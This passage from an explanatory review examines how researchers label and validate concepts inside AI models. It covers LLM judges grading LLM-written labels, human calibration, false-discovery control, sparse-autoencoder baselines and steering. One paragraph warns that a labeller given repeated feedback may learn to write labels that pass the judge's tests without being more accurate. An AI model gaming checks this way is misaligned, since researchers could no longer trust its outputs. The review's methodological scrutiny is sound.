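However, the study compared the weaker program's training with training on random positions but had no such control for the grandmasters, so it can't show what the grandmasters learned. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have picked up AlphaZero's general style, such as its willingness to give up material for space, rather than the separate concepts. One of the four, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, already knew the program well because he had co-written the earlier study of AlphaZero's chess knowledge.

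The scores are also an imperfect measure of understanding. In the final round, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but played a different one, which counted as wrong. In the first round, one grandmaster was marked right for finding AlphaZero's move despite missing some of the ideas behind it. On a later puzzle for the same concept, which involves playing for space while behind in material, that grandmaster chose a different move from AlphaZero's.

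The clearest success was a concept that combines improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. One grandmaster solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In one of the first puzzles, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop only to provoke a pawn move, then retreats to the square where the grandmaster would have put the bishop straight away. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that human players already provoke weaknesses like this. But AlphaZero may use the technique in a new way, which in one line includes giving up its queen.

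None of these concepts has a satisfactory name. In the journal version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) say that the concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying, and describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". That phrase would fit many positions unrelated to the concept, so the concept would fail a test of whether its label predicts where it applies, even if a grandmaster could learn it.

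### Testing whether people can learn a cluster

The same approach would work for a model's written reasoning. A mathematics teacher could study ten sentences from a cluster and ten from outside it, without being told the cluster's label, and then sort 20 new sentences, half of them from the cluster. Someone who guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. Other teachers could study a different cluster before taking the same test, and comparing the two groups' scores would separate the effect of learning the concept from that of getting used to the task.

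Unlike blind labelling, this test doesn't penalise people who understand a group but have no word for it. One weakness is that people can learn categories they would never choose to use. For example, a teacher could probably learn "checks a result, except by substitution" in a few minutes. Some of the new sentences should also separate the concept from surface cues such as "let me check".

The result also depends on who takes the test. Schut and colleagues chose world-class players because the concepts were more likely to be just within their reach. An ordinary club player might have learned nothing, even if the concepts were meaningful.

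### Teaching a model a new word

Researchers have so far tested invented words mostly on models. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added words to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. For each new word, they trained only the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. They used 2,100 examples, each containing a request for an answer with a chosen property, such as being a single sentence long, followed by an answer that had that property. They then asked the model what the word meant.

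To check the model's explanation, they replaced the new word in the request with the explanation and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. The results below show how much of the gap each version closed between the model's normal answers (0%) and the training examples (100%):

| Property | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
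| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of seven properties | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A stronger model summarised the model's answers to a questionnaire into long descriptions, which often worked nearly as well as the new word. But a description can have the right effect and still be a poor account of the concept. The description for wrong answers specifies random words, strings of characters and spelling mistakes. It produced answers that scored as even more wrong than the training examples, but a reader would expect it to produce nonsense rather than plausible but false answers.

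Some one-word synonyms affect models in ways no person would predict. Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. For a word that meant single-sentence answers, the model suggested "lack", among other synonyms. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4.

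Other synonyms seem to be left over from the training method. Each new word started as a copy of an existing one, and the words for frequent use of "like" and for wrong answers both started as "single". The model's synonyms for the "like" word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", which fit the starting word but not the concept. A model's account of a concept can therefore reflect how the researchers set up the experiment as well as what the model learned.

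In these experiments the researchers chose the properties, so the model was learning human concepts. In a small test in their earlier paper, Hewitt and colleagues instead trained a word on answers that an earlier Gemma model had itself rated highly. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. The word clearly affected the model's answers, but nobody tested whether people could learn what it meant. To test this, readers could study answers written with and without the word, then try to pick out from a new set the ones Gemma would rate highly.

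## When language models both write and grade the labels

In the experiments on invented words, two Google models interpreted "a lack answer" as a short answer, a meaning no person would have guessed. Similarly, if one model writes a cluster's label and another uses it to sort items, the label may score well because both models interpret it in the same unusual way.

Many studies use a labeller and a judge from the same developer. In the reasoning taxonomy that Venhoff and colleagues built, the labeller (o4-mini) and the judge (GPT-4.1-mini) both came from OpenAI. In other studies, a single model writes and grades the labels.

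### The circularity argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A label gets a high score if a judge can use it to tell members from non-members.
2. The judge and the labeller may share habits of reading.
3. If they share a misreading, the judge can successfully use a label that a person would misapply.
4. Therefore, a high score does not show that people would understand the label.

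Suppose a cluster contains ten sentences that begin with "Wait", and the labeller calls it "Expressing doubt". Only five of the ten express doubt. The others are like "Wait, a table would be quicker". The test adds ten non-members, two of which express doubt without the word "Wait". A judge that accepts every sentence with "Wait" and rejects the rest sorts all 20 correctly. A mathematics teacher who applies the label literally accepts five members and the two non-members that express doubt, and so sorts only 13 of the 20 correctly.

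When a sparse autoencoder or k-means forms the clusters, the judge doesn't decide which examples belong to them, so a misreading it shares with the labeller raises a label's score only if it follows the cluster's boundary. If both models thought "checking" meant "contains a number", for example, that label would score badly on a cluster of real checks. But the labeller sees the cluster's members before it chooses a label, so it will tend to choose words that fit them as it understands those words. The shared misreadings that remain will therefore often follow the boundary and score well.

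The reply is weaker when a language model also helped to form the groups. *Clio* clustered a model's descriptions of conversations, so the model's habits had already influenced the groups used as the correct answers. The reply fails altogether for ratings, such as the completeness score in the reasoning taxonomy, because the score is the judge's opinion.

Some evidence suggests that models share habits that people don't. At the finest level of the Act-ONOMY taxonomy, three models agreed with one another about twice as well as any of them agreed with a person. Models can share habits because of their instructions as well as their training. Venhoff and colleagues told both the labeller and the judge to consider a sentence's function rather than its topic, and a judge from another company would have received the same instruction.

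The argument is only that a high score is not enough to show that a label matches a human category; the label may still be good. If people apply labels much as model judges do, a judge's score is also evidence about people. Direct comparisons between judges and people are therefore needed to determine how far the scores can be trusted.

### Models in place of one annotator

The largest of these comparisons is by Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025), in *PROXANN*. They wanted a test that resembled the way researchers use groups of documents, so they gave annotators three tasks:

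1. Read seven documents and 15 keywords from a group, and write a label for the category.
2. Rate how well each of seven other documents fits that category, from 1 to 5.
3. Rank those seven documents by how well they represent the category.

The seven new documents ranged from strong members of the group to one almost unrelated to it. Language models did the same tasks, except that they ranked the documents by comparing them two at a time. Each model repeated the whole process five times, and the researchers averaged its answers.

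The texts were 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of bills from the US Congress. Two topic models and the clustering program BERTopic had sorted each collection into 50 groups, and the team tested eight groups from each. At least four online workers with university degrees annotated every group. Their labels were often close to the language models'. For one group, a language model wrote "Major League Baseball Players and History" and a person wrote "Professional baseball players".

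To find out whether a model could replace a person, the team left out one annotator at a time and checked whose answers were closer to those of the remaining annotators, the model's or the missing person's. This gives the probability that the model does at least as well as a randomly chosen person. Five of the six models did well on the rating task. The sixth, the small Llama 3.1 8B, did badly, at 0.22 and 0.30. The table compares the five models' results with how well people agreed among themselves. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

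| Texts | Agreement among people (alpha) | Probability that the model does as well as a person |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.55 to 0.71 | 0.52 to 0.57 |
| Congress bills | 0.31 to 0.37 | 0.61 to 0.67 |

Hoyle and colleagues conclude that the best models are statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator. But the models looked best where people agreed least. One likely reason is that answers near the middle score well when people are divided. If half of the annotators rate a document 1 and half rate it 5, a model that answers 3 has a typical error of 2 against their ratings, while each annotator's is about 2.8. Averaging five runs also makes a model's answers steadier than a single person's. The test allows a small margin too, so a model can pass while being slightly worse than a person.

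The low agreement on the bills probably reflects poor groups more than a badly designed task. When the team built six groups from Wikipedia's categories, people's agreement rose to 0.80 for the ratings and 0.86 for the rankings.

Language models did less well at judging whole groups. The team scored each group by how well an annotator's ratings matched the topic model's ordering of the documents, and ranked the groups by this score. The correlation between a language model's ranking and the human ranking was nearly always below 0.5. One person's ranking correlated no better with the other people's, at 0.09 to 0.41. So a language model can replace one annotator, but one annotator is a poor guide to which groups are best. A single model also can't reproduce disagreement among several people, which is one of the clearest signs of a bad group.

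The most important detail for the circularity argument is that each person applied a label they had written, and each model applied its own. The similar ratings suggest that models and people find similar categories in the same documents. But no one had to work from a model's label alone, so a model could have written a misleading label and still applied the right category. The annotators were also not experts, and the texts were English prose written by people, not a model's reasoning or an agent's commands.

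### Two researchers and 40 features

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, asked experts to read descriptions that a language model had written. Their system, DAFI, describes which texts activate a feature inside a network, which words become more likely when the researchers strengthen the feature, and how those texts and words are connected. For example, a feature might be active on "cat" and make "cute" and "lovely" more likely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote the descriptions and rated the connection from 1 to 5.

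Two researchers who had worked with sparse autoencoders rated the same connections for 40 features without seeing the model's scores or each other's. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.809 and 0.777 with the model's. If a rating of 4 or more counts as a pass, they agreed with the model on 38 and 37 of the 40 features, about as often as they agreed with each other (37).

This is good evidence that the judge was not simply favouring its own writing. But the researchers approved explanations with the evidence available, and did not use them to sort new texts. The sample also deliberately included low, middle and high scores, which makes the correlation larger than it would be in an ordinary sample. Most scores in an ordinary sample would be high, since 200 of the full set of 250 features had passed all the system's tests.

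### High agreement on items, lower agreement on scores

A judge can agree with people on nearly every prediction and still rank labels differently. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train sparse autoencoders that reduces feature splitting and absorption. To check their judge, GPT-5-mini, the researchers asked three people to describe 30 features and then predict which of 15 new texts would activate each one. The people's predictions matched the judge's 97.3% of the time. But when the researchers scored each feature by the share of correct predictions, the human and model scores correlated at only 0.74 on average, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across the three people.

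Both figures can be right because the features were easy. Each person made 450 predictions, so a mismatch of 2.7% is about 12 of them. In the main experiment, the judge was right about 92% of the time for features of these kinds, which would mean about 36 mistakes in 450 predictions, or roughly one per feature. Feature scores would then differ mostly by one or two predictions, and a dozen disagreements would be enough to reorder many of the features.

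The 97.3% figure therefore supports using the judge to estimate an average over many features, but not to decide which of two features has the better label. It is also weak support for small differences between methods, such as the judge's average scores of 0.924 for the new training method and 0.921 for the method it was built on. As in the study by Hoyle and colleagues, people worked from their own descriptions, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would have used the model's descriptions.

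Venhoff and colleagues tested the judge's use of labels more directly by having people do the same tasks as GPT-4.1-mini, which involve reading o4-mini's titles and descriptions. Agreement on the three taxonomy scores was between 0.45 and 0.52, measured by kappa or a correlation depending on the task. In the same study, a model that marked answers to mathematics problems as right or wrong reached a kappa of 0.88 against human marking, so the lower figures do not reflect careless annotators or a general weakness of models as graders. Deciding whether a sentence "applies a known formula" is harder than deciding whether an answer is correct.

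Agreement rose to a kappa of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.918 on categories the researchers considered well defined. This is reassuring if they chose those categories before comparing the answers. But if they called a category ambiguous because people and the judge disagreed about it, agreement on the rest was bound to be high. Either way, a taxonomy's overall score doesn't show which of its labels people would apply as the judge did.

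Such agreement leaves it uncertain how well a label would work for people. Suppose half of the items in a test belong to the category, and the person and the judge each accept half of the items. A kappa of 0.5 then means that they give the same answer for 75% of the items. If the judge sorts 90% of the items correctly, the person's score could be anywhere from 65% to 85%. It would be 85% if they differ on every item the judge gets wrong, and 65%, not much better than a coin toss, if they differ only on items the judge gets right.

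### When several models label the same text

Researchers can also compare labellers with each other. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 models openings with no topic, such as "Actually,", and collected 256,000 continuations. They then had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, name the subject of each text in its own words. GPT-OSS-120B had also written some of the texts, so it might have labelled those differently from the rest.

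As a check, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google and Claude 4.5 Opus from Anthropic also labelled 32,768 of the texts. Each pair of the three labellers chose the same category for 72% to 75% of the texts, and all three agreed on 63%. These figures count near-identical names, such as "sport" and "sports", as matches. Without that, agreement was about three percentage points lower.

Given these numbers, exactly two labellers agreed on about 28% of the texts and all three differed on about 8%, so a majority vote would settle about 92% of the cases. Kwon and Zou suggest such a vote to reduce bias, but it can't remove a bias that most models share.

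Many of the disagreements were reasonable. The most common were between medicine and biology, and between computer science and mathematics. A Python program that solves an equation fits both computer science and mathematics, but the labellers had to choose one. Such disagreements often cancel out in totals. With every labeller, more than half of the texts from the GPT-OSS models were about mathematics or programming, so that finding doesn't depend on which labeller was used. A claim about the share of biology alone would be less reliable.

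The next step would be to ask people which labeller was right, but Kwon and Zou had tried human labelling on about 100 texts and found it too expensive and not reliable enough. The texts ranged from dynamic programming to Bible study, and few people know all of these subjects well. This limits every comparison in this section, because when a person and a judge disagree about a proof, the person may have misread it. Labelling such texts takes at least two experts in each subject.

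Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, measured how far a labeller agrees with itself. They were looking for signs that a model had already found its answer and could stop reasoning. GPT-4o-mini read 100 records of reasoning and proposed kinds of step, which the researchers merged into 13 categories. It then assigned steps to these categories. When it repeated the task, its answers agreed with a kappa of 0.78. Its agreement with other models was lower:

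| Compared with | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Its own repeated answers | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 |
| A Llama model with 70 billion parameters | 0.46 |
| Mixtral | 0.39 |

GPT-4o-mini agreed most with the other OpenAI model, as one would expect if models from the same company share habits. Belkhiter and colleagues instead attribute the pattern to quality, because they consider the other two models weaker annotators. The results in the table fit both explanations. Testing a strong model from another company would help, because low agreement with it would point to shared habits rather than quality.

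### Controls for shared habits

Four controls deal with different parts of the problem:

| Control | What it can rule out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out items | The label fits only the examples the labeller saw | A shared misreading fits new items too |
| A judge from another company | The score depends on one family's habits | Most models share the habit |
| Shuffled labels | The score comes from chance or group sizes | The labels follow a consistent but wrong rule |
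| A human calibration sample | Models apply the labels differently from people | The sample misses rare clusters |

Rescoring with a second model is more informative when the two models are less closely related. Jin and colleagues rescored their features with GPT-5, which is in the same family as GPT-5-mini, and found correlations of 0.81 to 0.94. These are mostly higher than the correlations with people, but they are little help in detecting habits that the family shares. Liu and colleagues ran a stronger check, giving DeepSeek's descriptions to GPT-5.6-Sol without the original scores. The two models agreed on whether a description passed in 87.1% of cases for the words a feature promotes and in 80.4% for the connection between its two sides. If GPT-5.6-Sol mostly failed descriptions that DeepSeek had passed, that would suggest DeepSeek scored its own descriptions too high. Disagreements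 that ran equally in both directions would mean only that the scores were noisy.

Belkhiter and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini's labels to train small classifiers to recognise three kinds of step, such as "Verification". They then repeated the training with the labels shuffled at random among the steps, which kept each category the same size but broke any link between the labels and the text. With the real labels, precision and recall averaged over members and non-members of each category were between 0.76 and 0.90. With shuffled labels, precision and recall for the members alone were between 0.00 and 0.06.

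These numbers measure different things, so the gap between them is smaller than it looks. A classifier that always answers "no" has a recall of 0 for members and 1 for non-members, which averages to 0.50, so 0.76–0.90 should be compared with roughly 0.50. The difference is still clear, and it shows that GPT-4o-mini's labels follow some pattern in the text, but not that the pattern is verification. If the model had applied "Verification" to every step containing the word "wait", a classifier would have learned that rule even more easily.

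A researcher can test the labels by giving the judge mismatched ones from other clusters, similar to the errors planted for expert reviewers. If the judge sorts 85% of the items correctly with the right label and 80% with a label from elsewhere in the taxonomy, most of its success doesn't depend on the label's meaning. Running the method on a network with random weights is a separate control that tests whether a label describes anything the model has learned.

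Of the four controls, only human calibration can detect habits common to all models. People apply the labels to a random sample of the items the judge has sorted, and the researcher corrects the judge's score by the difference between the human and judge scores on that sample. Suppose the judge sorts 85% of 10,000 items correctly. On a random sample of 200, the judge gets 86% right and a person gets 78% right. The difference is 8 percentage points, so the estimated human score on all 10,000 items is 77%.

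The judge's answers make this estimate more precise only if the judge usually agrees with people. If they disagreed on 10% of the sample, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the 200 human answers alone. If they disagreed on 25%, as a kappa of 0.5 can imply, the margin would be about 7 points, and the researcher would do better to report the human result alone. Researchers can therefore use a small calibration sample to find out whether a judge would improve the estimate.

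Calibration is especially important when the labeller revises its labels in response to the scores. DAFI repeats this revision for up to ten rounds, and the number of features that passed every test rose from 20 to 200 out of 250. Much of that was probably real improvement, but a labeller that gets repeated feedback can also learn to write labels that pass the judge's tests without being more accurate.

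An early version of DAFI's scoring shows how easily this can happen. It counted how many of the ten words a feature promoted most were covered by the description, so a vague description could cover them all. Liu and colleagues then added a penalty for covering words that the feature makes less likely:

score = (promotion covered − suppression covered) ÷ total promotion

Suppose strengthening a feature raises the model's scores for "cute" by 3 and "lovely" by 2, and lowers its score for "fierce" by 2. "Affectionate words" covers the first two and scores 5 ÷ 5 = 1. "Adjectives" covers all three and scores (5 − 2) ÷ 5 = 0.6. Before the scoring change, both would have had a perfect score. A judge still decides which words a description covers, but the effects come from the network, so the labeller can't get a high score as easily through wording alone.

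### When a model searches for patterns

Models can also search for patterns in another model's behaviour and judge which of their findings are real. In the Google DeepMind paper *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such searches go wrong. A pattern here is a general claim, such as "when asked for a picture of a cat in a kitchen, the model usually makes the cat orange", which a few examples aren't enough to establish.

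The false discovery proportion is the share of reported patterns that are false:

false discovery proportion = false patterns reported ÷ all patterns reported

The false discovery rate is the proportion of reported patterns that are false, averaged over many repetitions of the search. The proportion counts as 0 if a search reports nothing. This rate differs from the error rate of a single test. Suppose a model tests 100 possible patterns, 10 of them real, and the test wrongly accepts 5% of false patterns. It will accept about 4.5 of the 90 false ones. If it also accepts 8 of the real ones, about 4.5 of the 12.5 reported patterns are false, a rate of 36%.

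The researchers tried five ways of having a language model search for patterns in a model's behaviour without statistical tests. In all five, the searching model decided what counted as a discovery. The simplest method was to ask the target model about its own behaviour. In the most elaborate, an agent chose its questions as it went and kept a research log. The patterns they looked for included writing longer recipes in French than in English, avoiding hedging words, and drawing people as right-handed.

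The team had no list of true patterns to check the results against, so they tried to reproduce each discovery with 100 new requests. For each one they calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing evidence at least that strong if the pattern were false. False patterns produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while real patterns mostly produce small ones. If 30 of 100 discoveries have p-values above 0.5, about 30 more false ones should fall below 0.5, for a total of about 60 false discoveries. The team used a similar method to estimate the false discovery rate, the share of reported patterns that are false, and got values from 0.4 to 0.95.

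### Correcting for false discoveries

The simpler of the paper's two corrections can be added to any of these searches. It works as follows:

1. The model spends half of its requests looking for patterns and lists the ones it believes in, up to a maximum number fixed in advance.
2. The researchers spend the other half on new requests that test each listed pattern, and calculate a p-value for each.
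3. They convert each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that is larger when the evidence is stronger.
4. They sort the patterns by e-value and keep as many from the top as the target rate allows.

An e-value is like the money a gambler would have after starting with one dollar and betting against the claim that there is no pattern. If there really is none, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, so a large sum is evidence of a pattern. One formula for the conversion is

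E = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen beforehand. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 0.0001 gives 50.

The rule for the last step is to find the largest k for which the k-th highest e-value is at least K ÷ (α × k), where K is the maximum number of patterns and α is the target false discovery rate. The researchers then keep the top k patterns. With a maximum of 10 patterns and a target of 10%, the threshold is 100 ÷ k. An invented list shows how this works:

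| Rank | p-value | E-value | Threshold | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 158 | 100 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.00005 | 71 | 50 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0002 | 35 | 33 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.001 | 16 | 25 | No |
| 5 | 0.01 | 5 | 20 | No |

If the other five patterns are weaker still, the rule keeps only three. The fourth would look convincing by itself, since a false pattern would produce evidence that strong only once in a thousand tests. The rule rejects it partly because the rule's guarantee has to hold however the patterns are related. This matters because a search will often produce overlapping claims, such as one about orange cats in kitchens and another about orange cats on sofas.

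In the experiments, which used a slightly less strict version of the rule, the correction brought the false discovery rate down to around the 10% target. It also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average for the same number of requests. Suppose an unaided search reports 100 patterns, of which 40 are true. With the correction, it would report about 26 true patterns and about three false ones. The shorter list is better for publishing the patterns as findings, though someone who plans to check every lead by hand might prefer the longer one.

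The team's main method, DISCO, recovers some of the lost discoveries by using the number of patterns actually tested. The simpler correction sets its thresholds by the maximum number, even if the search tests fewer. With a maximum of 50 instead of 10, every threshold in the table would be five times as high, and none of the patterns would pass.

To make this safe, DISCO restricts what the searching model can see. In each round, the model chooses a new or old pattern, and the program tests it on a new batch of outputs and multiplies the pattern's running e-value by the result. The program stops testing a pattern once its e-value reaches 50 or after three rounds. In the standard version, the model sees only which broad band each e-value falls in, never the outputs. If it saw everything, it could decide whether to keep adding patterns based on how lucky the results had been, and the final count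 would no longer be a fair basis for the thresholds.

Averaged over five tasks, DISCO found more true patterns than the other methods with the same 10% guarantee. The guarantee no longer holds if a false pattern reaches the upper limit, which has a probability of about 3% on average.

The same approach could help filter a taxonomy. A researcher could test whether a judge sorts new items better with each cluster's own label than with a label borrowed from another cluster, and keep only the labels that pass the correction. Every label would need new items, and rare clusters might not have enough.

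Controlling the false discovery rate limits findings that arise by chance, but it doesn't correct for models that misread text in the same way. A program can count the words in the recipes without a model as judge. But if a model has to decide whether a sentence hedges, its mistakes affect every p-value, and more data will only make the wrong result look more certain. Madras and colleagues also warn that a pattern may hold only for the kind of request used to test it. A reported tendency to draw orange cats, for example, might disappear when someone phrases the request differently.

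## Whether a label describes the model or only the text

A prayer that Claude writes at a user's request expresses religious devotion, but Huang and colleagues doubted that the devotion was Claude's own. They define a value as any normative consideration that guides how a model arrives at its response. Devotion guides the wording of the prayer, so it qualifies whether or not it is Claude's own. But they also distinguish between accommodating a request and endorsing the view behind it, and nobody can tell from the prayer alone which of these Claude did.

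Claude's willingness to write a prayer is weak evidence of devotion. Some argue that it implies some acceptance, because Claude refuses content it strongly disagrees with. But a model that would just as readily write a prayer for another religion, or a speech for an atheist, can't hold all of those views. A better test would vary the request. If devotion also appeared in advice about tax returns, the label would tell us something about the model, but if it appears only when users ask for devotional text, the label describes the task.

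Huang and colleagues measured how much each value's frequency varied across tasks by dividing its standard deviation by its average, so a lower number means a steadier value. "Transparency" (1.23), "helpfulness" (1.30) and "thoroughness" (1.42) were the steadiest, which makes them better candidates for values of Claude's own, but even their standard deviations were larger than their averages. Claude also repeated values that users had expressed, 20.1% of the time when it supported the user and 1.2% of the time when it strongly resisted.

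A label is apt if people agree that it describes the text, and faithful if it names something that affects what the model does. "Religious devotion" is apt for the prayer but may not name anything that affects what Claude does. Expert approval and blind labelling measure aptness. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change something in the model and see how its behavior changes, or work with a model whose tendencies they already know. They also need to know what score a label would get if the model had learned nothing.

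### Features in random networks

A feature inside a network is part of the model, but its label may describe only the text the network processes. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using networks that had learned nothing. They took several openly available Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the parameters with random numbers of about the same size. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the random and normal versions, and had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each autoencoder and judge the labels.

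The team relied mainly on fuzzing, the test with marked words. Scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest. As a control, the team gave the trained network a new random list of numbers for every word, even when the same word occurred twice, and scores fell to about chance.

Labels may fit a random network's features because the network still responds in a similar way each time it receives the same word. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "station", and a labeller can describe it correctly. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. Features in random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer, while those in trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those later features represented more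 abstract ideas.

These results show that a network can get a high average score without having learned the concepts in its labels. They don't show that a trained network's features are meaningless. The label "the word 'station'" would be correct for both a trained network and a random one, but in the random network it describes a regularity in the text that the network only passes on. The comparison casts the most doubt on labels that name particular words. A random network would be much less likely to produce a "checking" feature that covers both "Wait, let me check that multiplication" and "Putting x = 7 back into the equation gives 28, as it should", which share hardly any words.

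Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made part of the autoencoder random instead. In one version, they fixed each feature's direction in the activation space at random. In another, the directions could move, but only a limited distance from their random starting points. In a third, they fixed the weights that determine which texts activate each feature. The partly random autoencoders came close to fully trained ones on every measure:

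| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| How well single features pick out known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Using features to make targeted changes to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Reconstruction of the model's activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The third row is the most surprising because it comes from an intervention test, which should be harder to pass by luck.

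The partly random baselines could still learn a lot, however. The directions that could move had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, such a direction could reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction unrelated to where it started. Two unrelated directions in this experiment's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The language model had also been trained normally. Random directions in BERT had convincing themes too, because a trained network places similar texts close together. The labels can therefore still be meaningful, but the baselines' high scores show that a good score is hardly any evidence that an autoencoder has found the parts the model itself uses.

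Passing a labelling test can be weak evidence that a model uses a feature. Suppose that 90% of the features a model uses would pass, and 87% of arbitrary ones would too. If a feature is equally likely to be of either kind before the test, passing raises the probability that the model uses it from 50% to only 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.87), or about 51%.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check how many of those features an autoencoder recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, four autoencoder designs reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for about 71% of the variation. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. Venhoff and colleagues used TopK for their reasoning taxonomy,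 but they looked for at most 50 groups, so these percentages may not apply to their taxonomy.

### Stability when the training is repeated

A group that appears only with one random starting point is unlikely to describe the model. The small reasoning taxonomy did well by this standard. When Venhoff and colleagues retrained the autoencoder, about 93% of its features reappeared, compared with about 30% in large autoencoders. They matched features one to one, and the matched pairs had an average similarity of 0.886, though unrelated features might also score highly.

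They infer that the taxonomy comes from the arrangement of the model's activations and not from chance. But every run used the same sentences and the same model. If sentences about physics formulas always have similar activations, every run will find a physics group, even if applying such formulas is not a distinct kind of step for the model. Retraining on answers to new questions would be a harder test. Measuring the match rate on a random network would be another, since that rate might also be high.

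Low stability matters more for claims about the model than for the accuracy of a label. A label can correctly describe a feature that most other runs would not have found, but it can't support the claim that the model has a feature for that concept, because another run might have divided the same activity differently.

### Steering with a category

Venhoff and colleagues tested whether their categories affect behaviour by using them to change what a model writes. Each of their thinking models has a base model, the version that existed before it was trained to reason at length. They ran the thinking model's solutions through the base model and recorded every place where the two models would have produced different next tokens. The sparse autoencoder assigned each of these places to a category. For each category, the team trained a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the base model's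 activations, to make the base model more likely to produce the thinking model's token.

They combined the pieces in a hybrid. The base model writes the answer, and wherever the thinking model disagrees about the next token, the hybrid adds the vector for the category most active in the thinking model. The measure of success is

gap recovered = (hybrid's accuracy − base model's accuracy) ÷ (thinking model's accuracy − base model's accuracy)

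On a set of school mathematics problems, for example, the largest base model scored 69.5%, the thinking model 97.2% and the hybrid 95.5%. The hybrid therefore recovered 26.0 of the 27.7 percentage points between the base and thinking models, or about 94% of the gap.

Across three sets of problems, the four models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, averaged about 76%. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, which learn by imitating another model's written reasoning, but that figure seems to include a model trained in both ways. The four purely distilled models averaged about 8%.

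Controls on two of the reinforcement-learning models show that the choice of category matters. When the hybrid added the vector for a random category, recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the vectors with random ones of the same size made the hybrid do worse than the base model alone. But none of the controls divided the same places into arbitrary groups and trained new vectors on them. If such vectors worked equally well, the benefit would come from having several vectors to choose from, not from these particular categories. The thinking model also helps throughout, since its disagreement determines where the hybrid intervenes.

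The experiment tests the clusters much more than their labels, because the hybrid doesn't use the labels. If someone swapped "Arithmetic Computation" and "Answer Declarations", the hybrid would still add the same vectors in the same places and get the same scores. To test the labels, researchers could steer the base model with one vector at a time and ask readers to match the resulting passages to the labels. A label might fail this test even if its cluster passed the original steering test.

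The distilled models' categories may be right despite the low figure. The vectors act on the base model, which may be incapable of some kinds of reasoning that the distilled model copied from its teacher. Venhoff and colleagues prefer this explanation, but they accept that their method of finding vectors may have worked less well for these models. They also think the taxonomies of the two kinds of model are similar in quality. If that is right, good scores for a set of labels do not predict whether steering with the categories will work.

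### Prompting with the name of a strategy

Researchers can also put a label into a model's instructions. Lee and colleagues took the six criteria that reviewers had mostly approved and calculated how often three models answered correctly when they used each side of each criterion, such as "top-down" or "bottom-up" reasoning. They then told the models to use the more successful strategies, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 72.7% to 79.1%.

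The rise is less impressive than it looks, because the team applied the new instructions only to questions that the models had first answered wrongly and kept the answers that were already right. If 72.7% is the accuracy before any second attempt, the models corrected about 23% of their wrong answers (6.4 ÷ 27.3). Each question has four options, so random guessing would correct about 25%. Models tend to repeat their mistakes, so 23% could still be a real gain, but the fairer comparison is with second attempts that used random or unpromising strategies. Lee and colleagues ran both and concluded that some strategies are better than others, but they had chosen the best ones using results on the same sets of questions, which would make the advantage look somewhat larger than it is.

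Steering and prompting test different things:

| | Steering with a category | Prompting with a strategy |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers change | The base model's activations | The instructions |
| Effect of giving the group another name | None | The model receives a different instruction |
| What success would show | The cluster marks places where the same change helps | The model can act on the name and description |
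| What remains uncertain | Whether the name fits | Whether the model uses the strategy when nobody asks for it |

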